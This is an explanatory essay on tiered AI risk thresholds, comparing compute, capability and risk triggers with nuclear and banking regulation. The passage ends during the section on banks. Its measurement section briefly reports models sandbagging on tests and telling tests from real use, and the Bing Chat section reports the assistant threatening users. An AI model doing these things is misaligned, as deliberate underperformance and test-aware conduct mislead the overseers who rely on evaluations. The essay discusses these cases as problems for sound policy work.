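# Early-warning tiers in AI risk scales: setting thresholds below intolerable harm

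## What a risk scale is and where its alarms can be set

A risk scale is an ordered set of levels for grading a danger, from trivial to disastrous. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long set numerical limits on the risks they will accept. Since 2023, some developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have published their own scales, and the European Union has written others into law.

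A risk scale only sorts cases into levels. Someone has to decide what must happen when a case reaches a given level, including where the first compulsory response comes. Responses can be required only once harm has become intolerable, or also at one or more lower levels.

### Risk, tiers and triggers

In safety engineering, risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, injuries or money lost, and likelihood is how probable the harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk managers use "likelihood" and "probability" interchangeably, although statisticians do not. General business standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, including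 gains, but thresholds for dangerous technology normally concern only harm.

A limit on severity means little without a limit on likelihood. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) imagine a society that accepts an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but rejects both when the chances rise to 95% and 5%. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm, which can hide differences people care about: a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death. Regulators therefore often set the limit as a line through many pairs of likelihood and severity. The usual diagram shows a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and how often per year accidents kill N or more people on the vertical axis, and risks above the line are not allowed.

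A tier is a level of a risk scale that has a response decided in advance. A trigger is the measured value or event that moves a case into a tier, such as a test score or a report of an injury. Much of the literature uses the term "threshold" for the value at which the trigger fires.

The intolerable level is the point on the scale that a system must never reach, whatever the benefit. Some industries have a figure for it. British nuclear regulators, for example, call a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant per year (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). AI has no agreed equivalent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable risks broadly, as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, economies or social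 norms. The definition covers both single catastrophes and harm that builds up through a chain of events.

The vocabulary is not settled, and "critical" is easy to misread. Raman and colleagues use it for a level distinctly lower than the intolerable one. In OpenAI's safety framework, "Critical" is the capability threshold that covers the scenarios the company implicitly treats as unacceptable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a critique of such documents.

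A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as high voltage or dangerous germs. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an AI agent has a password to a hospital's records that it does not need, that is a hazard. If it starts deleting the records and an engineer stops it in time, that is a near miss. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, classes near misses as hazards. Keeping the terms separate is useful for counting, since a hazard may last for months and a near miss happens on a particular day.

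### What a scale can grade

For an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, a scale of possible harm would rank the attack's possible outcomes, from a few hours of slow computers to many patient deaths. A capability scale would rank models by how much of the attack they can carry out in tests. An incident scale would rank attacks that have taken place.

These scales draw on different evidence, which becomes available at different times. Analysts can estimate possible harm before anyone builds the model. Testers can grade capability once there is a model to test, though developers also forecast it from the size of the planned training run. Incidents can be graded only after they happen.

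Perset and Aranda classify AI hazards and incidents by whether the harm is potential or actual. Potential harm includes AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident, and serious AI hazards. Actual harm includes incidents, serious incidents and disasters. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The definitions cover a "series of events" as well as a single one, so many small incidents can add up to a serious one. The AI Act defines a serious incident separately, and its reporting duties use this definition, which includes a death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

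The most familiar AI risk scale, that of the EU AI Act, classifies kinds of use. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* summarises the four classes: unacceptable uses, which are illegal; high-risk uses, which are tightly regulated; limited-risk uses, which carry transparency duties; and minimal-risk uses, which the Act leaves mostly unregulated. The classes don't measure how close a particular system has come to causing a disaster, and a system does not move up a class as its behaviour gets worse.

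### Three kinds of threshold

A scale's triggers must be based on something measurable, whatever the scale grades. For frontier AI, the three main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and an estimate of the risk itself.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. In the best-known example, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. The European Commission says the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models. A 2023 US executive order required reports to the government above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can work it out before training starts.

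Training compute is a poor measure of danger because it is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk. A very large model may be harmless, and developers can produce a dangerous one without crossing the compute threshold. They can fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further for a particular purpose), reuse parts of other models, or use more compute when the model answers a question. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

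Extra compute at the time of use is the hardest of these to catch because it adds nothing to the training total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations but needs only 10²⁴ when the model makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. That model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists compute at the time of use among the factors that have become more important relative to the initial training run.

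A **capability threshold** is a trigger defined by what a model can do. Raman and colleagues cite Anthropic's red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which depended on whether a model reaches the level of a human expert. Capability is more closely related to risk than compute is, and testers can measure it at least roughly.

A capability harms nobody until someone uses it or the model acts on it. The risk depends largely on how many people want to do damage, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and gave less thought to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Capability tests can also err by being too lenient. Caputo and colleagues stress that a test gives only a lower bound, because a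 better prompt or better software around the model may bring out more than the testers saw. Some harms, such as the harms to fundamental rights that Ziosi and colleagues mention, never show up in a performance test.

Another criticism is that capability thresholds are often not tied to any stated amount of harm. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this only partial credit because the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to the definition. Without that link, readers cannot tell how much risk the thresholds allow.

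**A risk threshold** sets the limit directly in terms of likelihood and severity. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

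Risk is in principle the right quantity for setting thresholds, but nobody can yet estimate it well. Aircraft makers can draw on decades of failure records, but AI developers have no comparable data for a catastrophe that has never occurred, so for some risks the estimates are too uncertain to be useful. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Thresholds stated as an *increase* in risk also require a choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers compare a new model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If each model is compared only with the last one, total risk can rise a long way through increases that are each too small to trigger an alarm.

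Koessler and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of threshold cannot replace one another. They would use compute early on to pick out models for closer examination. Companies would then write down risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve.

### One scale, two designs

Choosing what to measure does not determine how many levels should trigger a response. The invented scale below grades a model's ability to attack electricity grids, and level 5 is intolerable. The two right-hand columns show different responses to the same five levels.

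| Level | What the model can do in tests | Single-alarm design | Stepped design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain published weaknesses in grid software | No duty | No duty |
| 2 | Find new weaknesses under a specialist's direction | No duty | Tell the regulator; test every month |
| 3 | Complete single stages of an attack on a replica grid | No duty | Also limit access to vetted users; tighten security against theft of the model |
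| 4 | Complete most stages, with a person filling the gaps | No duty | Also pause further training until outside experts have reviewed the model |
| 5 | Black out a country unaided | Stop development and withdraw the model | Stop development and withdraw the model |

Both designs have five levels, the same intolerable level and the same final response. In the single-alarm design, levels 1 to 4 carry no duties, so only level 5 requires action. In the stepped design, levels 2, 3 and 4 are early-warning tiers, which are set below the intolerable level to leave time to act.

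Suppose a model tests at level 2 in January, level 3 in April and level 4 in June. Under the single-alarm design, its developer may know this and choose to act, but has no obligation to do so. Under the stepped design, the developer would have had to inform the regulator, cut off most users and pause training by June. If the model would have reached level 5 in September, the developer's first duty came eight months earlier than it would have under the single alarm. But if the model would have stayed at level 4, the developer had to take all three steps for a model that would never have caused a national blackout.

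A single alarm also requires less of testers, who need only determine reliably whether the model has reached level 5. With steps, they must tell level 2 from level 3 and level 3 from level 4 as well. Caputo and colleagues hold that any tiering requires tests precise enough to make such distinctions.

Both designs are also used outside AI. Koessler and colleagues describe the single threshold as the simplest arrangement and note that many industries use two. British nuclear regulation has the upper threshold already mentioned, at one death in 10,000 per plant-year, and a lower one at one in a million, below which the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must follow a common rule for such middle regions and keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, Caputo and colleagues sketch four tiers, with "risky"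 and "dangerous" between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

### What companies promised in Seoul

The word "intolerable" entered AI policy largely through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu, made voluntary commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The second paragraph commits each company to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them and give examples. Each company may define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

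The phrase about mitigation means that a model may have a dangerous capability and still stay within the thresholds if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. If safeguards cannot do this, the company promises, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all.

In a separate pledge at the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This includes agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards.

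The companies' text does not require a tier below the intolerable threshold, though two passages come close. Companies must explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, which implies some action before a breach. Their assessments must also include "monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach", which requires some kind of graded measure. But the text sets no particular duty for a company whose model is close to a breach, and it lets companies decide when to take any earlier action. A signatory could keep these promises with a single-alarm scale, provided that it monitored how close it was to the threshold, although several have chosen to add steps below it.

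## The argument for tiers below the intolerable level

The Seoul commitments make companies monitor how close their models are to an intolerable threshold, but they attach no particular duty to any lower level. The case for compulsory duties at lower levels rests on five premises:

1. Safeguards and rules take time to put in place.
2. Measurements of AI risk are uncertain and may understate it.
3. Smaller harms often come before larger ones.
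4. Responses agreed in advance are harder to dodge under commercial pressure.
5. Lower tiers produce data that improve the scale.

The argument for lower tiers depends mainly on delay and uncertainty. If tests can miss part of what a model can do, the model may already be past the intolerable level when a test triggers a warning, and a slow response makes matters worse. The other premises are about how well lower tiers would work in practice, and they hold better for some kinds of harm than for others.

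### 1. Safeguards and rules take time

As Raman and colleagues point out, a developer that controls access to a model can make it unavailable very quickly. If nobody needed any other response, a single alarm might be enough, at least for harms that stop once the model is unavailable.

Most other responses are slower. Nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), so its safeguards have to be ready before release. Laws take longer still. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

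Defences outside the AI industry also take time to build, as even critics of AI restrictions accept. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical of limits on what AI companies may release, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks and that fixing this will take investment and planning. They say governments should build early-warning systems, among other things.

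### 2. Measurements are uncertain and may understate the risk

The uncertainty is well documented, but the errors go in both directions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, and they could overstate its danger in the same way.

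Other errors make a model look safer than it is. In some experiments models have done worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern called "sandbagging", and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models.

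Estimates of the risk itself are rougher than test scores. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how accidents could unfold and how likely each path is. Because AI lacks those industries' failure records, they recommend estimating its risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor guide close to a limit, because a model that seems to carry half the permitted risk could carry five times the limit.

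Underestimating risk may allow irreversible harm, while overestimating it delays a useful product. Even if both errors were equally common, underestimating would be worse. This is a good reason to act before the measured risk reaches the intolerable level, though it does not settle how much earlier.

### 3. Smaller harms often come before larger ones

Caputo and colleagues expect cyberattacks to cause relatively minor harms first, because attackers will exploit easy weaknesses in poorly protected systems before difficult ones in hardened systems. Existing channels for reporting cyber incidents would pick up many of these early attacks, which would serve as "practical evaluations" of the technology. The mechanism is plausible, but their memo includes no data to test it.

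The history of the internet gives this argument some support. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that worms, programs that spread by themselves through networks, did billions of dollars of damage. These harms were serious but fell short of catastrophe, and they prompted defenders to offer rewards for reporting flaws, automate testing and improve patching.

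One weakness in this reasoning is that a poorly defended system may still be important. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals and power grids as vulnerable targets. If the first easy target is a hospital, the first observed harm could be several deaths.

Outside cybersecurity, the pattern is less reliable. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that many engineering disasters follow a long period of normal operation. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and they write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A scale that graded only harm would have given no alarm before the tenth launch, but one that graded hazards might have, because there had already been safety warnings.

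The premise also does not establish how often small harms lead to large ones. Even if most catastrophes follow smaller harms, most small harms may not lead to a catastrophe. A tier triggered by every small harm will therefore produce some false alarms, in which no serious harm would have followed.

### 4. Responses agreed in advance are harder to dodge

AI companies have commercial reasons to put off a costly response. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which also present the most risk. If a company has said publicly what it will do at a given test result, it has less room to dismiss that result when a launch date is approaching.

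This argument supports deciding in advance, though, which a single-alarm scale also does. Lower tiers add smaller commitments that take effect earlier. Notifying a regulator and testing every month costs a company little, whereas withdrawing its main product could ruin it. The company is more likely to keep the smaller commitments, and if it does, outsiders will know about the model before the company is due to withdraw it.

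Someone also has to enforce the agreement. Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. Caputo and colleagues think outside auditors and government mandates might reduce corner-cutting but would not end it, and warn that companies could gain undue influence over both. A company that cannot ignore a trigger may still be able to respond to pressure by choosing an easier test.

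### 5. Lower tiers produce data

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that occasionally became aggressive and threatened its users. Nobody was hurt, and Microsoft patched the problems. But according to Casper and colleagues, it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. A low tier with a reporting requirement could have given regulators and other developers that information while the stakes were still low.

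A tier adds information when it requires testing and reporting, but limits on access reduce information because fewer people use the model and there are fewer chances to see how it fails. A successful response also makes the trigger harder to judge. If a company tightens its safeguards at level 3 and no attack follows, nobody can be sure whether the safeguards prevented one or the trigger was a false alarm.

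### Where the argument fails

Some catastrophes may happen without smaller incidents first, and an engineered pandemic is the clearest example. A terrorist group might do no visible harm until it released a virus that spread around the world, so a scale based on minor incidents would give no warning. In such cases, the tiers must be defined by capabilities or hazards, without requiring observed harm.

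Developers have already acted on this basis, without waiting for an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Triggers can also track hazards outside the model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and they want better screening of synthetic biology orders. A rise in suspicious orders detected by such screening could be one trigger. Caputo and colleagues suggest writing out a full disaster scenario and setting a lower tier at the point where part of it occurs. For risks where that is impossible, they would fall back on capability tiers.

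If a model jumps from level 1 to level 5 between two tests, the tiers in between give no lead time before it reaches the intolerable level. The usual reply is to test earlier and more often. Caputo and colleagues propose forecasting a model's capabilities before training, testing it at checkpoints during training and again afterwards, and re-examining released models when new techniques make them more capable. They concede that forecasting is harder for specialised biological models and for models that reason at length when answering.

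More frequent testing shortens the time a capability gain can go undetected but does not eliminate it. Wisakanto and colleagues class capability jumps as "known unknowns", which assessors know about but cannot characterise well. A large enough jump will skip the warning tiers however they are spaced, so some precautions should not wait for a test result. Caputo and colleagues want a high-risk model to be protected against theft from the start of its development.

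Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make harmful statements about a demographic group. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that such models still express subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. A scale based on complaints might show an improvement because the obvious cases are gone.

Here too, the answer is to look for the hazard directly instead of waiting for a victim to report it. This works less well if the capability is also hidden, as in sandbagging. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports, which some jurisdictions have begun to introduce, give regulators information beyond test results.

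The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* says that key governments and institutions hesitated despite early warning signs of COVID-19. It attributes the delay partly to uncertainty about the virus and partly to a failure to recognise that events had reached a threshold. A warning is easier to ignore when it obliges nobody to act, so each tier needs to carry a specific duty, even a small one.

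Relying on capabilities lets a scale warn of a pandemic, but it makes this problem worse. A model may have a dangerous capability for years without anyone using it to do harm, so capability triggers will fire more often with no visible consequence, which makes the scale's warnings easier to dismiss.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma arises partly because researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and partly because developers know much more about their models than governments do. Bengio and colleagues take no side and make no specific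 policy recommendations.

Lower tiers ease the dilemma by dividing one large decision into several smaller ones. A government needs only modest evidence to require monthly tests, but much better evidence to stop a company from training a model. If the tests turn out to be pointless, the government can drop them fairly easily. But someone still has to choose the first trigger while knowing very little.

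*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions from modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm. On that definition, a government that responds to a worrying test result is acting on evidence, even if no harm has been observed yet.

### The case for waiting for demonstrated harm

Many politicians, investors and academics set a stricter standard. In his message vetoing SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only once people understand AI's *marginal* risk, the risk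 it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote all three to argue against them.

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute turns this view into a legislative proposal. He asks the US Congress to block certain new AI rules for a limited time. At a minimum, the ban would stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, which would rule out most state-level capability tiers. Laws on unfair business practices, civil rights and product recalls would still cover any harm that occurred. Thierer argues that the delay would protect small companies and give officials time to find out which problems deserve new rules.

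In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer does accept stronger grounds for precaution when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". An engineered pandemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that AI makes one highly probable. Supporters of early tiers think even a small chance of such harm justifies action, which is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

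Economists have modelled this disagreement. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that this assumes people learn simply by waiting. If some harms appear only when people use the technology, slower adoption also means slower learning.

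Some invented numbers show how Gans's model works. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, so a society that could learn nothing should refuse it. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and that society can then stop. Society still expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it has a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second. If second-period outcomes count 0.9 times as much as first-period ones, the average gain over both periods is 0.43. If society cannot stop, the damage continues in the harmful case, and the same plan loses 0.38 on average.

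The argument for learning through use is therefore strongest when people can reverse their decision. It applies better to chatbots in schools than to open-weight models that could help someone build a weapon. Gans's own policy advice is close to a stepped design. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to restrictions. They argue that limits based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than limits based on demonstrated harm, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. Their alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from an attack. They give the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted for fear that it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and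 encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

They also doubt that restrictions on AI would achieve much, since open-weight models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. But they accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their objection is therefore much stronger against a tier that cuts off users or halts training than against one that requires tests and a report.

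*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, demands a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, but it also calls for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues criticise the article at length.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and the industry pays for much of the research. They add that tobacco's defenders also called for more evidence, including a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco case shows that people can misuse a demand for proof, but those who call for more evidence about AI could still be right.

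Their better argument is that some regulation exists to produce evidence. If a government rejects reporting duties because nobody has demonstrated harm, any harm is less likely to be discovered, and the case for waiting will look stronger than it is.

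## How nuclear power and banking grade trouble before disaster

Nuclear and banking regulators have run tiered scales for decades, so there is a record of how lower tiers work in practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades faults at power plants by colour, usually before they cause an accident. The International Nuclear Event Scale rates events from 0 to 7 after they happen. A US law called prompt corrective action makes regulators sort banks by how much capital they hold and act when it runs low. Congress wanted the law to limit the cost of bank failures, but it did little to limit that cost in the crisis that began in 2007.

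Much of the difference comes from what each scale measures. A leading measure changes well before the harm, while a lagging measure changes only when the harm is close or has already happened. A bank's capital, for example, usually falls before the bank fails, but only after many borrowers have stopped repaying their loans, when it may be too late to save the bank.

### The colour bands at US nuclear plants

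A reactor suffers core damage when its fuel overheats and starts to break down. The NRC uses models of each plant to estimate how likely this is in a given year. When inspectors find that an operator's poor work has degraded part of a plant, they or specialist analysts estimate how much the fault has raised that likelihood. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets the cut-offs for each colour rating, and its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the responses.

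| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | The operator fixes the fault; normal inspections continue |
| White | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | The operator analyses the cause; inspectors make an extra visit to check the analysis |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors also check how far the problem extends; the NRC's regional head or a deputy meets senior managers |
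| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors examine the whole organisation, including its safety culture; the operator makes written commitments to improve and meets the commissioners, normally within six months |

Each cut-off is ten times the one before. A second set of cut-offs, for large early releases of radioactive material, is ten times stricter at every colour. Findings in areas such as security and emergency planning can receive the same colours under other criteria.

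Suppose a plant's normal chance of core damage is 10 in a million per year, and a badly maintained pump raises it to 60 in a million while the pump is out of action. If inspectors find the fault after a tenth of a year, it has added 5 in a million to that year's risk, which is graded White. If nobody notices for a whole year, it has added 50 in a million, which is graded Yellow. The estimate is a leading measure because it rises when a safeguard is missing, even if the plant has run normally throughout and nobody has needed the safeguard yet.

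The first warning, White, also comes well below the limit. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the US limit on the total chance of core damage as one in 10,000 per reactor per year. A White finding starts at an increase of one hundredth of that limit, and a Red finding would use up the whole limit by itself.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) explains that the wide bands leave room for variation in the assumptions behind an estimate. Even an error of a factor of ten moves a finding by only one colour. The NRC also wants outsiders with technical knowledge to be able to follow the assumptions, partly so that nobody can manipulate an analysis to get a particular result. The same transparency rule would be useful for AI developers.

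Extra inspection is almost automatic, but shutting a plant down, the most expensive response, depends on the NRC's judgement. A White finding brings an extra inspection. A Red finding requires a letter recording the operator's commitments, but the NRC can choose whether to impose the other heavier measures available at that level, including a shutdown order. A separate category, "unacceptable performance", bars a plant from operating. It has no numerical cut-off, and a plant enters it when the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public.

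After a Red finding, inspectors must also examine, under NRC instructions, whether the regulator's oversight process responded properly to the plant's earlier decline. If a plant reaches Red without passing through White or Yellow, someone has to find out why.

The NRC's colours grade only faults that result from an operator's poor performance. If a well-maintained part fails at random, the NRC counts that as part of the plant's normal risk and deals with it under other procedures. Copying this limit would be a mistake for an AI scale, because a dangerous capability can appear in a model even when its developer did nothing wrong, and the scale still has to register the danger.

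### Adding up small faults

The NRC grades each finding as if the plant had no other faults at the time. It combines findings through the rules that set how closely it oversees a plant, and those rules became weaker in 2026. Previously, three White findings in one broad area of safety could move a plant up to the Yellow level of oversight. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) reports that the commissioners ended this in January. White findings that the operator discovers itself also no longer raise the level of oversight, although inspectors still follow them up.

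NRC staff had recommended the changes to improve efficiency (Gavrilas, 2025, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*). The president had also ordered the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. In a statement that the NRC published, one commissioner voted against dropping the combination rule. No plant had reached the Yellow level through White findings since 2015, which the commissioner thought could mean that the programme was working. It could also mean that the rule was unnecessary, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its many reforms, including those to reactor oversight.

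The exemption for faults that operators find themselves has some merit, because it gives them a reason to look. Dropping the combination rule is harder to justify in an early-warning system, because several small faults in one area may have a common cause that no single fault reveals. A similar problem arises in AI when developers compare each new model only with the last one.

It is hard to say how much the colour bands have improved safety. No US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the system only began in 2000. The bands are good evidence that a regulator can run a stepped scale on a leading measure for 26 years, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevents disasters.

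### The International Nuclear Event Scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to help governments, journalists and the public understand how serious an event is. Events at level 0 have no safety significance, those at levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and those at levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was rated 5 and Chernobyl 7.

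Each level on the scale is about ten times as severe as the one below. For releases of radioactive material, level 5 covers hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity, here adjusted for how harmful the material is), level 6 covers thousands to tens of thousands, and level 7 covers anything greater. Steps of this size let one short scale cover both a minor leak and a catastrophe. But the top level has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima share a rating even though Chernobyl released several times as much.

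An event that releases no radioactive material can still get a rating of up to level 3 if it weakens a plant's layers of protection, so the lower levels include some near misses. Even these ratings come after the event, and the scale does not specify what a plant's operator or government should do next.

An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011. The Japanese regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4 the next day, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April, after most of the radioactive release had occurred. The final increase came from better estimates of the total release, not from a sudden worsening at the plant.

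On 12 March, when the provisional rating was still no higher than 4, the government ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. If the law had required an evacuation only at level 7, the order would have come a month later.

The scale can still serve its purpose, which is communication. Designers of AI scales could copy its tenfold steps and simple public labels. But a rating that depends on the total harm will keep changing while investigators collect evidence, so it is a poor trigger for urgent action.

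### Prompt corrective action for banks

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and repaid everyone it owed. Losses reduce capital first, which protects depositors. If a US bank fails without enough assets to repay its depositors, a federal insurance fund covers most deposits and bears the loss.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused regulators of acting too late and too gently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 72 banks that struggled to meet minimum capital standards. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), it found that in about half the cases regulators' efforts had not raised capital or corrected the underlying causes. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. The GAO judged that they could and should have taken stronger action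 in 37 of the 72 cases, and proposed a system of "tripwires" that would compel regulators to act.

Congress created such a system later that year. These were its tiers in 2011, though regulators have since raised some of the ratios:

| Tier | Total capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, unweighted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
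| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | None |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

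Core capital is mainly shareholders' equity. The risk-weighted ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, adjusted for how risky each asset is. A bank becomes undercapitalised if it falls below the minimum for any one of the three ratios, even if the other two are strong. It falls into the lowest tier if its tangible equity is 2% or less of its total assets.

On paper this is a good stepped design. The tiers are clear, the responses get stricter, and regulators have to act. The last trigger is also above zero capital, so a bank closed at that point should in principle be able to repay its depositors in full.

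The 2008 crisis was the first serious test of these tiers. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the GAO followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest tiers between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without entering any of the three tiers, and losses as a share of assets were similar for both groups.

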